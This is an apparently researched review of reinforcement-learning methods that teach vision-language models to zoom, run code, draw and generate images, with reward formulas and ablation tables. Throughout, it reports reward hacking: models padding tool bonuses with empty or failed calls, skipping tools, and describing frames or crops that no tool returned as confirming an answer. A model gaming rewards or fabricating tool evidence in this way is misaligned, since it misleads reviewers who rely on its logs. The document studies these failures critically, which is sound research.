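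With both the cold start and the bonus, tool use fell for the first 50 steps, stayed level for roughly 150 and then climbed to about 80% of rollouts. This climb is stronger evidence that tools helped than the high tool use of DeepEyes, because the curiosity bonus is zero above the 30% target and can't have pushed the model from there to 80%. Rollouts with tools must have started to earn more reward from correct answers alone. This still doesn't prove that the content of the crops mattered, because a second round of reasoning could help by itself. Zhao and colleagues also later found that the outputs of both Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes often describe a target as visible in crops that don't contain it.

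### What each part of Pixel Reasoner contributed

Su and colleagues tested versions of the model on V\*, TallyQA-Complex (counting), MVBench (video) and InfographicVQA (questions about infographics, scored by how closely the text of an answer matches the reference answer).

| Version | V\* | TallyQA-Complex | MVBench | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
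| Cold start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |
| No curiosity bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| No cold start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| No examples with mistakes | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| Full system | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

The cold start alone improved the model's score on V\* but lowered its scores on the other three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then raised those three above their original levels. The version trained without the curiosity bonus had stopped using its tools by the end of training, but it still gained 10.7 points on V\*, compared with 13.9 for the full system. As with DeepEyes, a model can get most of the improvement on V\* without zooming.

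The version trained on examples without deliberate mistakes learned to exploit the reward. It called its tools more often at first, but more and more of the calls failed, and it hadn't learned how to respond to a failure. Su and colleagues found rollouts in which the model ignored an error message and still reached the correct answer through text. It received both the curiosity bonus for the failed call and the main reward for the answer, which they call reward hacking.

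One of their failure examples shows how misleading the model's text can be. The model asked for frames from a video of a person making a salad and received only an error message. It then wrote that the selected frames showed the person continuing to prepare the salad and shuffling some letters on the table. A program could easily catch this by checking whether the call returned an image, but someone who read only the model's text would have no reason to doubt it.

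### Comparing the 2025 scores

The 2025 V\* scores of 90.1% for DeepEyes and 84.3% for Pixel Reasoner come from different test set-ups, so they are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues list Pixel Reasoner at 80.6%, and Helm and Gurevych list DeepEyes at 85.6%. Scores for the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, range from 70.4% in Su and colleagues' paper to 78.5% in Zhao and colleagues', a larger difference than the gap between the two systems.

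Helm and Gurevych compared the rewards more fairly by training the same model with each in a single set-up. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 74.8% with the DeepEyes-style reward, 74.3% with the Pixel Reasoner-style reward, and 72.6% with reinforcement learning but no tool. The choice between the two rewards therefore seems to matter little for accuracy. The difference in the original scores is probably due more to the data and testing than to the rewards.

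### S1-VL and the opposite exploit

*S1-VL* (2026) describes a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, that ScienceOne AI trained for scientific questions. It edits images by writing Python code, and its developers wanted it to avoid needless calls. Their first reward for this behaviour was:

$$R_{\text{old}} = 0.5\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer. The consistency term $r_{\text{con}}$ averages two scores from a judge model, one for whether the reasoning supports the answer and one for whether the last crop contains enough information to answer the question. The efficiency term $r_{\text{tool}}$ takes its maximum value for zero or one tool call and a lower value for two or more.

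A rollout with no calls therefore got the full efficiency score. It also avoided the judge's check on the crop, which made a high consistency score easier to get. Calling a tool could earn more reward than answering directly only if it made the answer more accurate, and early in training direct answers were more reliable. The model ended up never calling a tool.

ScienceOne AI changed the formula to:

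$$R_{\text{new}} = 0.5\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{con}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{tool}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

Badly formatted output now receives −1 overall. The new term $r_{\text{bonus}}$ is 1 if the model makes at least one call. The efficiency term is now 0 for no calls and 1 for one call, and for $n$ calls up to the limit of eight it is:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{(n-1)\pi}{7}\right)$$

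The effect is easiest to see for rollouts with a correct answer and reasoning that supports it, assuming that a direct answer gets full marks for consistency:

| Rollout | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, crop contains the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, crop does not contain the evidence | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The new formula removes the reason to avoid tools, but it rewards a useless crop more than no crop. A response with eight calls would still earn 0.90 if the last crop were good. ScienceOne AI says the design encourages tools only when they improve reasoning and accuracy, but that doesn't follow from these numbers. Still, with the judge, a relevant crop earns 0.15 more than an irrelevant one, while the DeepEyes reward doesn't distinguish between them.

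The published training curves compare the reward before and after the change. ScienceOne AI reports that the reward became more stable and takes this as confirmation that the model no longer collapses to using no tools. This is weak evidence, because a model that never calls a tool can also earn a steady reward, as happened under the old formula. A curve of tool calls per question would show whether the collapse had stopped. The finished model scored 92.7% on V\* and 93.5% on HR-Bench 8K, well above the 2025 systems, but it is over four times their size, and the scores don't isolate the effect of the new formula.

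The empty code blocks in DeepEyesV2 and the missing calls in S1-VL have the same cause. Both rewards included a term that used the number of calls, which is easy to count, as a stand-in for whether the calls were useful. DeepEyesV2 made calls with no content because the count earned a bonus, and S1-VL made none because a low count earned full marks. Accuracy doesn't reveal either behaviour on questions that the model can answer from the original picture, because the answer is still correct.

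Of the two failures, skipping the tool is easier for a reviewer to spot, because the log contains no calls. When the model makes a pointless zoom and answers correctly, the log looks like a careful inspection, and the reviewer has to examine the crop to find out that it wasn't one. Changing the reward or penalty for a call can move a model from one failure to the other. Avoiding both requires a reward that depends on what the crop shows, as in CodeV, or training questions that the model can't answer without the crop.

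## Mini-o3, Thyme and PyVision-RL: longer searches and image-editing code

*Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepEyes can zoom up to six times but uses its tool only about once per question on HR-Bench 4K. One zoom is enough when the target is easy to locate, but when the first crop misses, the model has to notice, go back and look elsewhere. Lai and colleagues trained Mini-o3 to do this for dozens of turns. Other groups replaced the zoom tool with Python, so that the model can also rotate a picture, raise its contrast or calculate something from it. Longer searches and Python both give a reviewer more to inspect, but both created new problems with rewards.

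### Questions that need a search

Lai and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, wrote 4,000 training questions and 500 test questions for VisualProbe, at three levels of difficulty. The pictures are large, the targets are small, and many other objects distract from them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model, gets 23.9% of the hard questions right, and DeepEyes gets 35.1%.

Mini-o3's only tool is zoom. Each call also specifies which image to crop, either the original or any earlier crop, so the model can return to a previous view and try a different part of it.

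For the cold start, Lai and colleagues wrote six example rollouts by hand and prompted an existing vision-language model to imitate them on new questions. They kept about 6,000 rollouts that ended in a correct answer. In one of the six examples, the question is what number appears below "207784". The rollout starts with the guess that this is a truck's licence plate, but a crop of the truck's front shows no plate. Several crops later, a "4" appears at the top edge of the view, and shifting the box upwards reveals the full number with a 6 beneath it.

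Another example teaches the less useful habit of guessing before looking. The question is what a sign on a wooden wall says, and the text suggests "meeting room" before the first crop. After three crops, the answer is "Meeting Room". When a model imitates this, it is harder to tell whether the crops affected its answer.

### Rollouts that run out of turns

During reinforcement learning, Mini-o3 gets an outcome reward with no bonus for using tools. A judge model compares the text of Mini-o3's answer with the reference answer and is not given the crops.

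Lai and colleagues allow only six turns during training, to save time. Early on, more than 20% of rollouts reached that limit, or filled the context, without giving an answer. Standard GRPO gives these rollouts zero reward and usually a negative advantage, so the model learns to answer sooner, whether or not it has found the target. Their fix, "over-turn masking", multiplies each advantage by a mask:

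$$A'_i = M_i A_i$$

The mask $M_i$ is 1 for a rollout that finishes and 0 for one that runs out of turns or context. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are right, 8 are wrong and 4 are unfinished. The right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. The unfinished ones get 0 instead of the −0.58 they would get without the mask.

Running out of turns is now better than answering wrongly. In this group, a guess has a positive expected advantage only if its chance of being right is above 25%, the group's average. This encourages an unsure model to keep looking. A model could in principle exploit this by never answering, but it would then earn no reward for correct answers, and Mini-o3 averages only 6.5 turns in testing.

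Lai and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on VisualProbe, in percent:

| Version | Hard | Medium | Easy | Average turns in correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard training questions | 35.8 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 4.8 |
| No cold start | 25.4 | 18.7 | 57.3 | 1.0 |
| No masking | 32.2 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Full system | 44.4 | 47.9 | 67.4 | 5.5 |

The cold start matters most. Without it, the model takes one turn and does barely better on the hard questions than before training. The version trained without hard questions scores about the same as DeepEyes on the hard test questions, so training on similar questions seems to explain much of Mini-o3's lead there.

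Pixel Reasoner also had a cold start, yet it stopped using its tools under an outcome reward. Mini-o3 may have kept using its tools partly because of the limit on its picture size. The limit was 1 megapixel for the versions in the table and is 2 for the final system. When Lai and colleagues raised it to 12, the model averaged 1.0 turns and its accuracy on the hard questions fell from 48.0% to 36.1%. A 12-megapixel picture takes up roughly 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the model's context, which leaves little room for crops. The lower limit leaves more room and also blurs the first view. Even the 3.6-megapixel street photograph with the cart would have to shrink, so a crop from the original file would contain detail missing from the first view.

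### More turns at test time

Mini-o3 trains with a limit of six turns but can take up to 32 in testing. Its accuracy on the hard questions keeps rising as the limit goes from 4 to 32, and it scores 48.0% in the main comparison. Of its correct rollouts, 53.3% take one to three turns, 32.4% take four to seven, and 14.2% take eight or more. Searches of eight or more turns, which are longer than any in training, therefore account for about 7 of the 48 points. In the version without masking, only 1.1% of correct rollouts take that many turns.

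Part of the rise is automatic, because a rollout that reaches the limit has no answer to score, and a higher limit lets more rollouts finish. That part doesn't show that looking longer improves an answer the model could already have given. A fairer test would require an answer at every limit. *Neos* (2026), a later system that searches the web and crops pictures for up to 50 turns, has a similar rule. On turn 50 it loses its tools and must answer from the evidence it has collected.

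The evidence on allowing longer searches during training is mixed. Lai and colleagues say that cutting the training limit from 16 turns to 6 shortened a run from ten days to about three, with negligible effect on accuracy. But in a separate comparison, a model trained with a limit of 12 turns learned more slowly than one trained with a limit of 6 and ended up more accurate.

### Thyme replaces the zoom tool with code

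*Thyme* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2025) starts from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trains it to write Python. A single block of code can crop, enlarge and rotate a picture and raise its contrast, or do a calculation. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, executes the block and returns the new picture or number.

Small models often make minor coding mistakes, so the sandbox repairs them. It fixes indentation, imports common packages, fills in missing variables such as the image path, and keeps variables from earlier code blocks. If a variable's name contains "box" or "coord", the sandbox treats its values as crop coordinates and adjusts them to fit inside the image. It blocks code that would delete, move or rename files, and it stops anything that runs for more than ten seconds.

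These repairs complicate one of the main attractions of code, that anyone can rerun it. The logged code may differ from the code that ran, so a reviewer who runs it elsewhere could get an error or a different crop. An exact repeat needs the same sandbox, which Zhang and colleagues have released.

The first of two training stages is a cold start on about 500,000 examples, including many that need no code. To make rotation examples, Zhang and colleagues rotated images by 30 to 335 degrees and gave the true angle to the model that wrote the solutions, because existing models could rarely determine it without help.

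The training loss excludes everything the sandbox returns. When the loss included this output, the model tended to make up sandbox results, and its V\* score fell from 76.4% to 72.7%. Excluding the output raised the score to 78.5%. A log from the version that included it could contain tool results that no tool produced, a more basic failure than an irrelevant crop. Zhang and colleagues also train only on the last round of most multi-round examples, because the model otherwise learned to write a poor first attempt and then correct it.

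The second stage is GRPO with four rollouts per question. The training set includes 10,000 new questions about objects that fill at most 5% of a high-resolution picture. The reward is:

$$r = r_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\, r_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

For the consistency term, a larger Qwen model checks whether the last 500 characters of the reasoning agree with the answer. This can catch a contradiction in the text, but it misses cases where the model being trained misreads a crop and gives an answer that matches the misreading.

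### Different randomness for text and code

GRPO needs varied attempts at each question. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Variation is useful in reasoning but risky in code, where one stray character can make the whole block fail.

When Zhang and colleagues used a high temperature throughout, most of the code in their training rollouts was invalid. Rollouts with code then received lower rewards than those without, and the model wrote code less and less often. Thyme therefore samples text at a temperature of 1 and code at a temperature of 0.

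This limits exploration because the crop coordinates are part of the code. The model can crop different regions in different rollouts only if the text before the code differs.

Thyme scores 82.2% on V\*, up from 76.4% for the starting model, and 72.0% on HR-Bench 8K, up from 65.3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks contain few rotated or low-contrast pictures, so the scores provide little evidence of whether the new operations work.

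### Code that does nothing

Zhang and colleagues also tried a code reward, equal to the share of the model's code blocks that ran successfully and given only when the answer was correct. The model wrote more code, but some of it cropped simple charts, did trivial sums or consisted only of comments. A comment-only block always runs, so it counts as a success, while a real crop might fail.

The placeholder comments in *DeepEyesV2*, a system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, are the same exploit. They appeared in a pilot experiment that used the DeepEyes tool bonus without a cold start. The evidence is a plot of tool calls and response length, and a description of what the code blocks typically contained. The plot can show that the model made one call per question, but not that the calls were empty, and it is unclear how often they were. Thyme's similar finding makes the account more convincing.

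*DeepEyesV2* proposes fixing this with a cold start. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote example rollouts with code that actually ran, and the developers kept those with correct answers and no errors. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only accuracy and format. The finished model still uses its tools, but on fewer questions than before reinforcement learning, and the number of calls varies a lot between questions.

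This remedy combines two changes. The cold start seems to have kept the model writing code, since without it the model stopped doing so under much the same reward. The placeholders probably disappeared because the model was no longer rewarded for writing code.

The cold start also accounts for most of the improvement on V\*. With tools, the model scored 63.9% before training, 78.5% after the cold start and 81.8% after reinforcement learning. The untrained model also scored 78.5% without tools, which means that much of the improvement only recovered accuracy the model had lost by using them.

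### PyVision-RL pays for every call

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, combine a cold start with a tool bonus. They call the decline in tool use during training "interaction collapse" and blame weak incentives and poor selection of rollouts. Their reward for a rollout with $n$ tool calls is:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1\,n & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

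Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this one grows with every call. A correct answer with three calls earns 1.3, whether or not the calls helped.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues also remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, so an advantage is the reward minus the group average. This limits the effect of the bonus on easy questions. When all rollouts are correct and half make one call, the advantages shrink from ±1 to ±0.05.

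As with DeepEyes, the bonus can still penalise a correct direct answer. If eight rollouts are all correct, seven with two tool calls and one with none, the average reward is 1.175, so the direct answer gets an advantage of −0.175.

Rollout selection makes such cases rarer. At each training step, the system generates eight rollouts for each of 32 questions. It discards rollouts with broken code and questions whose rollouts all earned the same reward, then trains on the 16 remaining questions whose rewards have the highest standard deviation. The group with one direct answer would rank low because its standard deviation is only 0.07. A group with four wrong answers and four correct ones that used two calls each has a standard deviation of 0.6. If one of the correct rollouts in that group had answered directly, its advantage would be about +0.43, because the wrong answers lower the average reward.

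In training, the number of tool calls rises with this bonus and quickly falls to a low level without it. Because the bonus rewards tool calls directly, the rise shows that the incentive works but not that the extra calls are useful. Accuracy is a better guide to that, and the version without the bonus was slightly more accurate early on, falling behind only after about 500 of the 700 training steps. Allowing four turns in training instead of two raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 1.93 points at step 600.

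A comparison with Mini-o3 suggests the tool bonus may not be essential. The image version of PyVision scores 88.7% on V\*, 78.1% on HR-Bench 4K and 74.3% on HR-Bench 8K. Mini-o3 scores 88.2%, 77.5% and 73.3% without one. The systems differ in other ways, but both have a cold start with multi-turn examples, and both avoid penalising some behaviour that standard GRPO would discourage.

### What a reviewer gains and loses

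The record of a long search shows where the model looked and what it ruled out. In one of Mini-o3's rollouts, the model takes 18 turns to find a round road sign in a lakeside village and read the number 30 on it. A reviewer can find the turn where the sign first appears and check whether the model looked in sensible places before that. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark for visual search in crowded scenes, examines models' searches in the same way. On one question about a partly hidden object, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the target at its third step and answered correctly, while GPT-5.2 and two other commercial models never reached it.

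Reading 18 turns takes time, though, and the text can be misleading. In Mini-o3's handwritten example about the sign on the wall, a sentence about moving the box down for a better view comes between two calls with identical coordinates. This may be a mistake in the published figure. A program that reran the calls would detect the repetition immediately, but a person reading the explanation could easily miss it.

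Many steps also add nothing. *S1-VL* reports redundant operations and uninformative images throughout existing training data. It converts examples where image operations helped little into text-only ones, to teach the model when an edit is worth making.

Code records details that a displayed picture doesn't, such as the exact angle of a rotation, but the explanation beside it may be wrong. In one of Thyme's examples, the code rotates a picture by 172 degrees. According to a comment, this angle comes from the end of the filename, but the filename is "OCR_55251.png", which doesn't contain 172. The model then describes a bar over only the last digit of a decimal, and two sentences later a bar over all six digits. Rerunning the code would reproduce the rotation but wouldn't resolve either problem.

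Code can also compute an answer that isn't visible in the picture. When asked for the length of a triangle's side, Thyme runs a short program that multiplies 0.5 by 9 and prints 4.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the model confused two sides of the triangle. Although the printed number looks like a measurement, the program never used the picture. A reviewer therefore has to check how the model got the inputs, which it did outside the code.

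Code that uses the picture and runs successfully can still produce an irrelevant crop. When asked for the number on a train, Thyme wrote "2001" in its first passage, then cropped an unrelated region and wrote that the crop confirmed 2001. The answer was correct and the code ran without errors, so neither an outcome reward nor a code reward would have detected the false confirmation. Researchers have since corrupted the crops made by Thyme and Mini-o3 to test how much the models depend on them.

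PyVision's video version avoids part of this problem. It loads the video only into the Python environment, and the model sees just the frames its code selects. The log therefore contains all the visual evidence the model had, although the model could still guess from the wording of the question. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, it scores 44.0% with about 5,000 visual tokens per question, compared with 38.0% and about 45,000 for the starting model.

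## ViLaSR and Visual Planning: models that draw or generate images

Unlike a crop, a drawing adds something to the picture. A model can give coordinates to a program, which draws a box or a line on top of the original image, or it can generate the whole next image itself. If the model has the program draw a box labelled "cart" around a lamp post, the label is wrong but the lamp post is still visible. If it generates the street scene itself, it can replace the lamp post with a cart.

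### ViLaSR draws boxes and lines

In *Reinforcing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models with Interwoven Thinking and Visual Drawing*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained ViLaSR to answer questions about space, such as where a path through a maze ends or how large an object in a video is. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same base model as DeepEyes, but gave it no zoom tool because their questions concern the relations between objects rather than fine detail. ViLaSR can only draw boxes, which mark objects, and lines, which trace paths or connect things.

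Each call specifies an image, a set of coordinates and a label. A program returns a copy of the image with the mark added, and the model can then draw on the copy. For a video, the model receives 16 frames and can mark any of them.

In one example, ViLaSR has to measure a telephone in a video. It fails to locate the telephone in frames 5 and 12, finds it in frame 13, and converts its size from pixels to centimetres by comparing it with a monitor and a pair of headphones. A reviewer can see whether the box in frame 13 fits the telephone. But the conversion also depends on the monitor's real size, which the model has to assume, and the boxes and lines it draws can't show whether that assumption is right.

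### Three stages of training

The cold start uses 33,000 rollouts from a larger, 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wu and colleagues kept only rollouts with a correct answer, drawing operations that ran, and at least three rounds of thinking.

In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on about 7,800 of its own rollouts that reached the right answer and appeared to include a self-correction. A program counts a self-correction whenever the same label appears in two steps with different parameters. This test can count changes that don't correct anything. The image is one of the parameters, so marking "telephone" in frame 5 and again in frame 12 would count, even if both boxes were correct. Moving a good box onto the wrong object would count too.

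The third stage is GRPO on 40,000 questions, with eight rollouts each and this reward:

$$S = \mathbf{1}(S_{\text{correct}} > 0)\,(S_{\text{correct}} + S_{\text{format}})$$

The format score $S_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if every drawing operation runs and 0 otherwise. For multiple-choice questions, $S_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Numerical questions have ten tolerances for relative error, from 5% to 50%, and $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the fraction of them that the answer meets. If the true distance is 10 metres, an answer of 9.7 scores 1, 12.3 scores 0.6 and 14.7 scores 0.1. Adding a format score of 1 brings the rewards to 2, 1.6 and 1.1. An answer of 15.5 gets no reward even with a format score of 1, so the largest jump in reward comes from getting within 50% of the true distance.

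The reward contains no bonus for using tools, but the rollout rules similarly encourage drawing. A rollout ends with zero reward if the model takes a step that contains neither a drawing nor a final answer. The model may answer immediately, but it can't reason over several steps without drawing. Repeating an identical drawing or accumulating more than 42 images also ends the rollout.

The reward does not depend on whether the model's marks are in the right place, though for the mazes it easily could. Each maze question gives a starting point and a list of moves and asks which of four destinations they lead to. Wu and colleagues score only the letter the model chooses. Because a program generated the mazes, a program could also work out the true path and compare it with the line the model drew.

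### Did the drawing help?

The table compares ViLaSR's scores, in percent, with those of its starting model and SpaceR, a model of about the same size that reasons about space in text alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SpaceR | ViLaSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 33.7 | 38.6 | 98.2 |
| SpatialEval-Real (photographs) | 58.5 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| VSI-Bench (video) | 32.7 | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| SPAR-Bench (several views) | 31.7 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
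| MMSI-Bench (several views) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 30.2 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4 points over the starting model. Most of it comes from the mazes, and without them the average gain is 6.8 points. ViLaSR's training had also included mazes, with 10,000 maze questions in the reinforcement learning stage alone.

SpaceR is the closest model here to a version of ViLaSR without drawing, since ViLaSR takes some of its video questions from SpaceR's training data. ViLaSR scores 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than SpaceR on the last three benchmarks, but this comparison is rough because the models differ in much else besides drawing.

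A proper test would train the same model on the same questions with text alone, as Zheng and colleagues did for DeepEyes. The ViLaSR ablations instead remove training stages, and every version can still draw, so they provide only indirect evidence. Without the second stage, the model drew 85.0% fewer boxes and 70.5% more lines, yet its accuracy changed by no more than a point on the VSI-Bench question types that Wu and colleagues discuss. Wu and colleagues conclude that re-examining objects with boxes is key to accurate spatial reasoning. The results seem to fit better with the view that most of the full model's boxes made little difference to its answers, though the extra lines may have served some of the same purpose.

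Reinforcement learning made the model draw less and answer more accurately. The version without it drew 159.4% more boxes and scored an average of 9.21 points lower on numerical questions and 4.07 points lower on multiple-choice ones. The untrained model was less accurate when prompted to draw than when it didn't draw, similarly to the untrained models that lost accuracy when they zoomed.

### Lines and points on charts

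In *OpenThinkIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a 2-billion-parameter model a larger set of tools and trained it on questions about charts. Two of the tools draw a horizontal or vertical line at a given coordinate. Another takes a description such as "the highest peak" and returns the coordinates of that point. To read a bar chart, the model could locate the top of a bar, draw a horizontal line through it, and find where the line meets the axis.

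The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 28.83 points over the same model after its cold start. Both versions had been trained to use the tools, so this gain measures the benefit of the extra training and does not show how much drawing lines helps.

A line drawn by such a tool will be horizontal and at the requested height, but it may miss the top of the bar. The pointing tool has to interpret the description, so the mistake might be the tool's rather than the model's. Wu and colleagues avoided specialised perception tools partly because they limit what a model that relies on them can perceive. In ViLaSR, the model supplies the coordinates itself, which also makes the source of an error clear.

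A box specifies a location, so a program can reward it directly if the true location is known. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give points or boxes for the objects it mentions in its reasoning. Points worked well for counting, while explicit grounding rewards helped boxes most on spatial tasks.

### Visual Planning generates the next state

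In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed text from the reasoning altogether. They trained LVM-7B, a model pretrained only on images and video. It receives a picture of a grid and generates a new picture of the grid after each move until the plan is complete. The three tasks are FrozenLake, where a character crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes; Maze; and MiniBehavior, where an agent picks up a printer and puts it on a table.

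In Visual Planning, the sequence of pictures is itself the answer, whereas a crop in DeepEyes is supposed to support an answer given in words. The model therefore has no separate answer that it could have reached without the pictures. A reviewer needs to check whether each picture is a legal continuation of the one before.

Training starts with random walks, which teach the model to depict legal moves but not to plan. After this stage, it solves only 11.1% of FrozenLake puzzles. Xu and colleagues also considered starting from a model trained on optimal routes, but that model kept generating the same move. When all the candidates get the same reward, GRPO provides no training signal.

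During reinforcement learning, the model generates ten candidates for the next picture, and a program scores each of them:

1. It converts the old and new pictures to greyscale and divides them into grid cells.
2. It finds the cell in the new picture that best matches the cell where the player stood in the old one, and takes this as the player's new position.
3. It works out which move leads from the old position to the new one and whether the rules allow it. In a maze, for example, the player can't cross a wall.
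4. It also looks for cells whose pixels have changed a lot. A move should change the cell that the player left and the cell that the player entered. If only one has changed, the player has vanished, which is illegal.
5. It looks up how far both positions are from the goal on a map computed by breadth-first search.

The reward is 1 for a legal move that brings the player closer to the goal, 0 for any other legal move, and −5 for an illegal move.

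If four of the ten pictures show progress, three show wasted moves and three show illegal ones, the mean reward is −1.1 and the standard deviation is about 2.59. Under the standard GRPO formula, the advantages are +0.81 for progress, +0.43 for a wasted move and −1.51 for an illegal one, so training reinforces wasted moves too. If a later group has seven progressing moves, three wasted ones and no illegal ones, the advantage of a wasted move is −1.53. With the large penalty, the model therefore learns to follow the rules before it learns to find good routes.

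### What the picture plans achieved

The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved by a shortest legal route, with no mistake anywhere.

| Model | Plans in | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | Text | 72.0 | 21.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised | Text | 68.6 | 60.9 | 31.3 |
| LVM-7B, supervised | Images | 75.4 | 59.0 | 33.8 |
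| LVM-7B, reinforcement learning | Images | 91.6 | 74.5 | 75.8 |

With supervised training, planning in images was barely better than planning in text. Reinforcement learning then raised the image model's average score by more than 24 points. Xu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for text planning only on FrozenLake, where it reached 60.1% at best, below the 68.6% from supervised training.

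Visual Planning attributes the text model's weaker results to the step of turning the picture into words. Text models trained to describe the grid before planning got the layout wrong in 22–26% of their descriptions. That is a plausible cause, but the image model also received better feedback. It got a reward for each move, while the text model got one reward for its entire list of moves, which makes it harder to learn which move was wrong. The two models also had different training before the experiment. The results show that a model can learn to plan in pictures, but they are weaker evidence that pictures work better than words.

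The ability doesn't extend far beyond the training puzzles. On FrozenLake, the model solved 82.4% of 6-by-6 grids, the largest size in training, but only 20.4% of 7-by-7 grids.

The model also still made illegal moves despite the penalty. Between 25% and 37% of its failed plans contained at least one, compared with 61–78% for the supervised version. Given the failure rates, about 3% of all its FrozenLake plans and 6–7% of its plans for the other two tasks included an illegal move. In the published examples, players vanish, teleport, walk through walls or move left and right at the same time. In one maze, the model makes an illegal move and then plans an optimal route from the resulting position. Someone who looked only at the end of that plan could easily miss the illegal move, but a program that checks each transition would catch it.

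### ThinkMorph learns from examples

Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkMorph to alternate between text and generated pictures, using supervised learning alone. They started from Bagel-7B, which can interpret and generate images, and used about 24,000 examples of four tasks. The generated picture shows a reassembled jigsaw, a route through a maze, a red box around an object or a highlighted part of a chart. ThinkMorph generates the whole photograph again to add the red box, whereas ViLaSR would have a program draw it.

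Gu and colleagues trained the same model in three ways, which makes for a cleaner comparison than the one in *Visual Planning*. Accuracies are in percent:

| Task | Text only | Images only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 49.17 | 85.50 | 86.67 |
| Jigsaws | 63.50 | 61.25 | 73.75 |
| V\* | 56.02 | 58.63 | 63.87 |
| Charts | 81.66 | 73.08 | 79.78 |

Generated pictures helped a lot with navigation, and adding text to them made almost no difference there. On charts, text alone did best, probably because the model could already read the relevant values. The version trained on all four tasks scored 67.02% on V\*, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.44% in the same tests without generating images. The starting models differ, but regenerating a photograph is not a strong way to find small objects in it.

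Gu and colleagues report that the model began to zoom, fill in missing areas and make other edits that were not in its training examples, and that these edits made up as much as 10% of its visual operations on some benchmarks. They call the edits precise and effective. In one case, the model generates a close-up of a bell pepper to determine whether it is red or yellow.

A generated close-up is much weaker evidence than a crop, because a crop copies the pepper's colour from the photograph, while ThinkMorph has to generate it. If ThinkMorph was already going to answer "yellow", it may well generate a yellow pepper, and the close-up would then only repeat that answer while appearing to confirm it. A reviewer would have to check the colour against the original photograph.

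Gu and colleagues also claim that the model skips the picture when it doesn't need one. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, it reasoned in text alone in 5.3% of cases. They report that it was right in 81.25% of these, compared with 73.96% when it had to generate pictures for the same questions. But they also say that the pictures led to the same answers less efficiently, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-point difference in accuracy.

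### Rewards for generated pictures in 2026

Several groups have since applied reinforcement learning to models that mix text with generated images. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) points out that earlier methods trained only the text generation, not the generation of intermediate images. Its system, BRAID, trains both, using a vision-language model to score how useful each intermediate image is to the reasoning. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) focuses on the transitions between text and images, which it supervises step by step.

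*CLEAR* (2026) deals with degraded photographs. It trains text and image generation jointly, using a reward based mainly on whether the answer is correct. It argues that a generated image should be judged by how much it helps reach the correct answer, not by how it looks.

But a generated picture can be useful without being accurate. Suppose a photograph shows a blurred licence plate, and the model generates a sharp version with partly guessed digits. If the guess is right, an outcome reward reinforces the guessing as well as the answer. A judge that scores usefulness might also rate the image highly, since a sharp plate is easy to read. A reviewer would then see clear digits that are illegible in the original photograph.

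*UniGRPO* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness. Its model reasons in text before generating an image, and only the final image earns a reward, so the model can be rewarded for a good image even when its reasoning is flawed. The paper suggests adding rewards for the intermediate steps.

### Checking a drawing against the original

When a program draws a mark on an image, a reviewer can redraw it from its coordinates, or subtract the original image from the annotated one to see what the model added. The drawing is therefore an exact record of a claim, such as "the telephone is here", though the claim may still be false.

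Subtraction is much less informative for a generated picture, because small differences can appear anywhere. The pictures in *Visual Planning* contain visible flaws, but these hardly affected the plans. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own pictures with clean ones at each step, its score on FrozenLake rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. A checking program therefore has to tolerate harmless flaws but still detect a missing player. Their program can do this because a grid allows only a few next states, all of which are available to the program. They acknowledge that more complex scenes would need another method, such as a model that judges each transition, but that model can also make mistakes.

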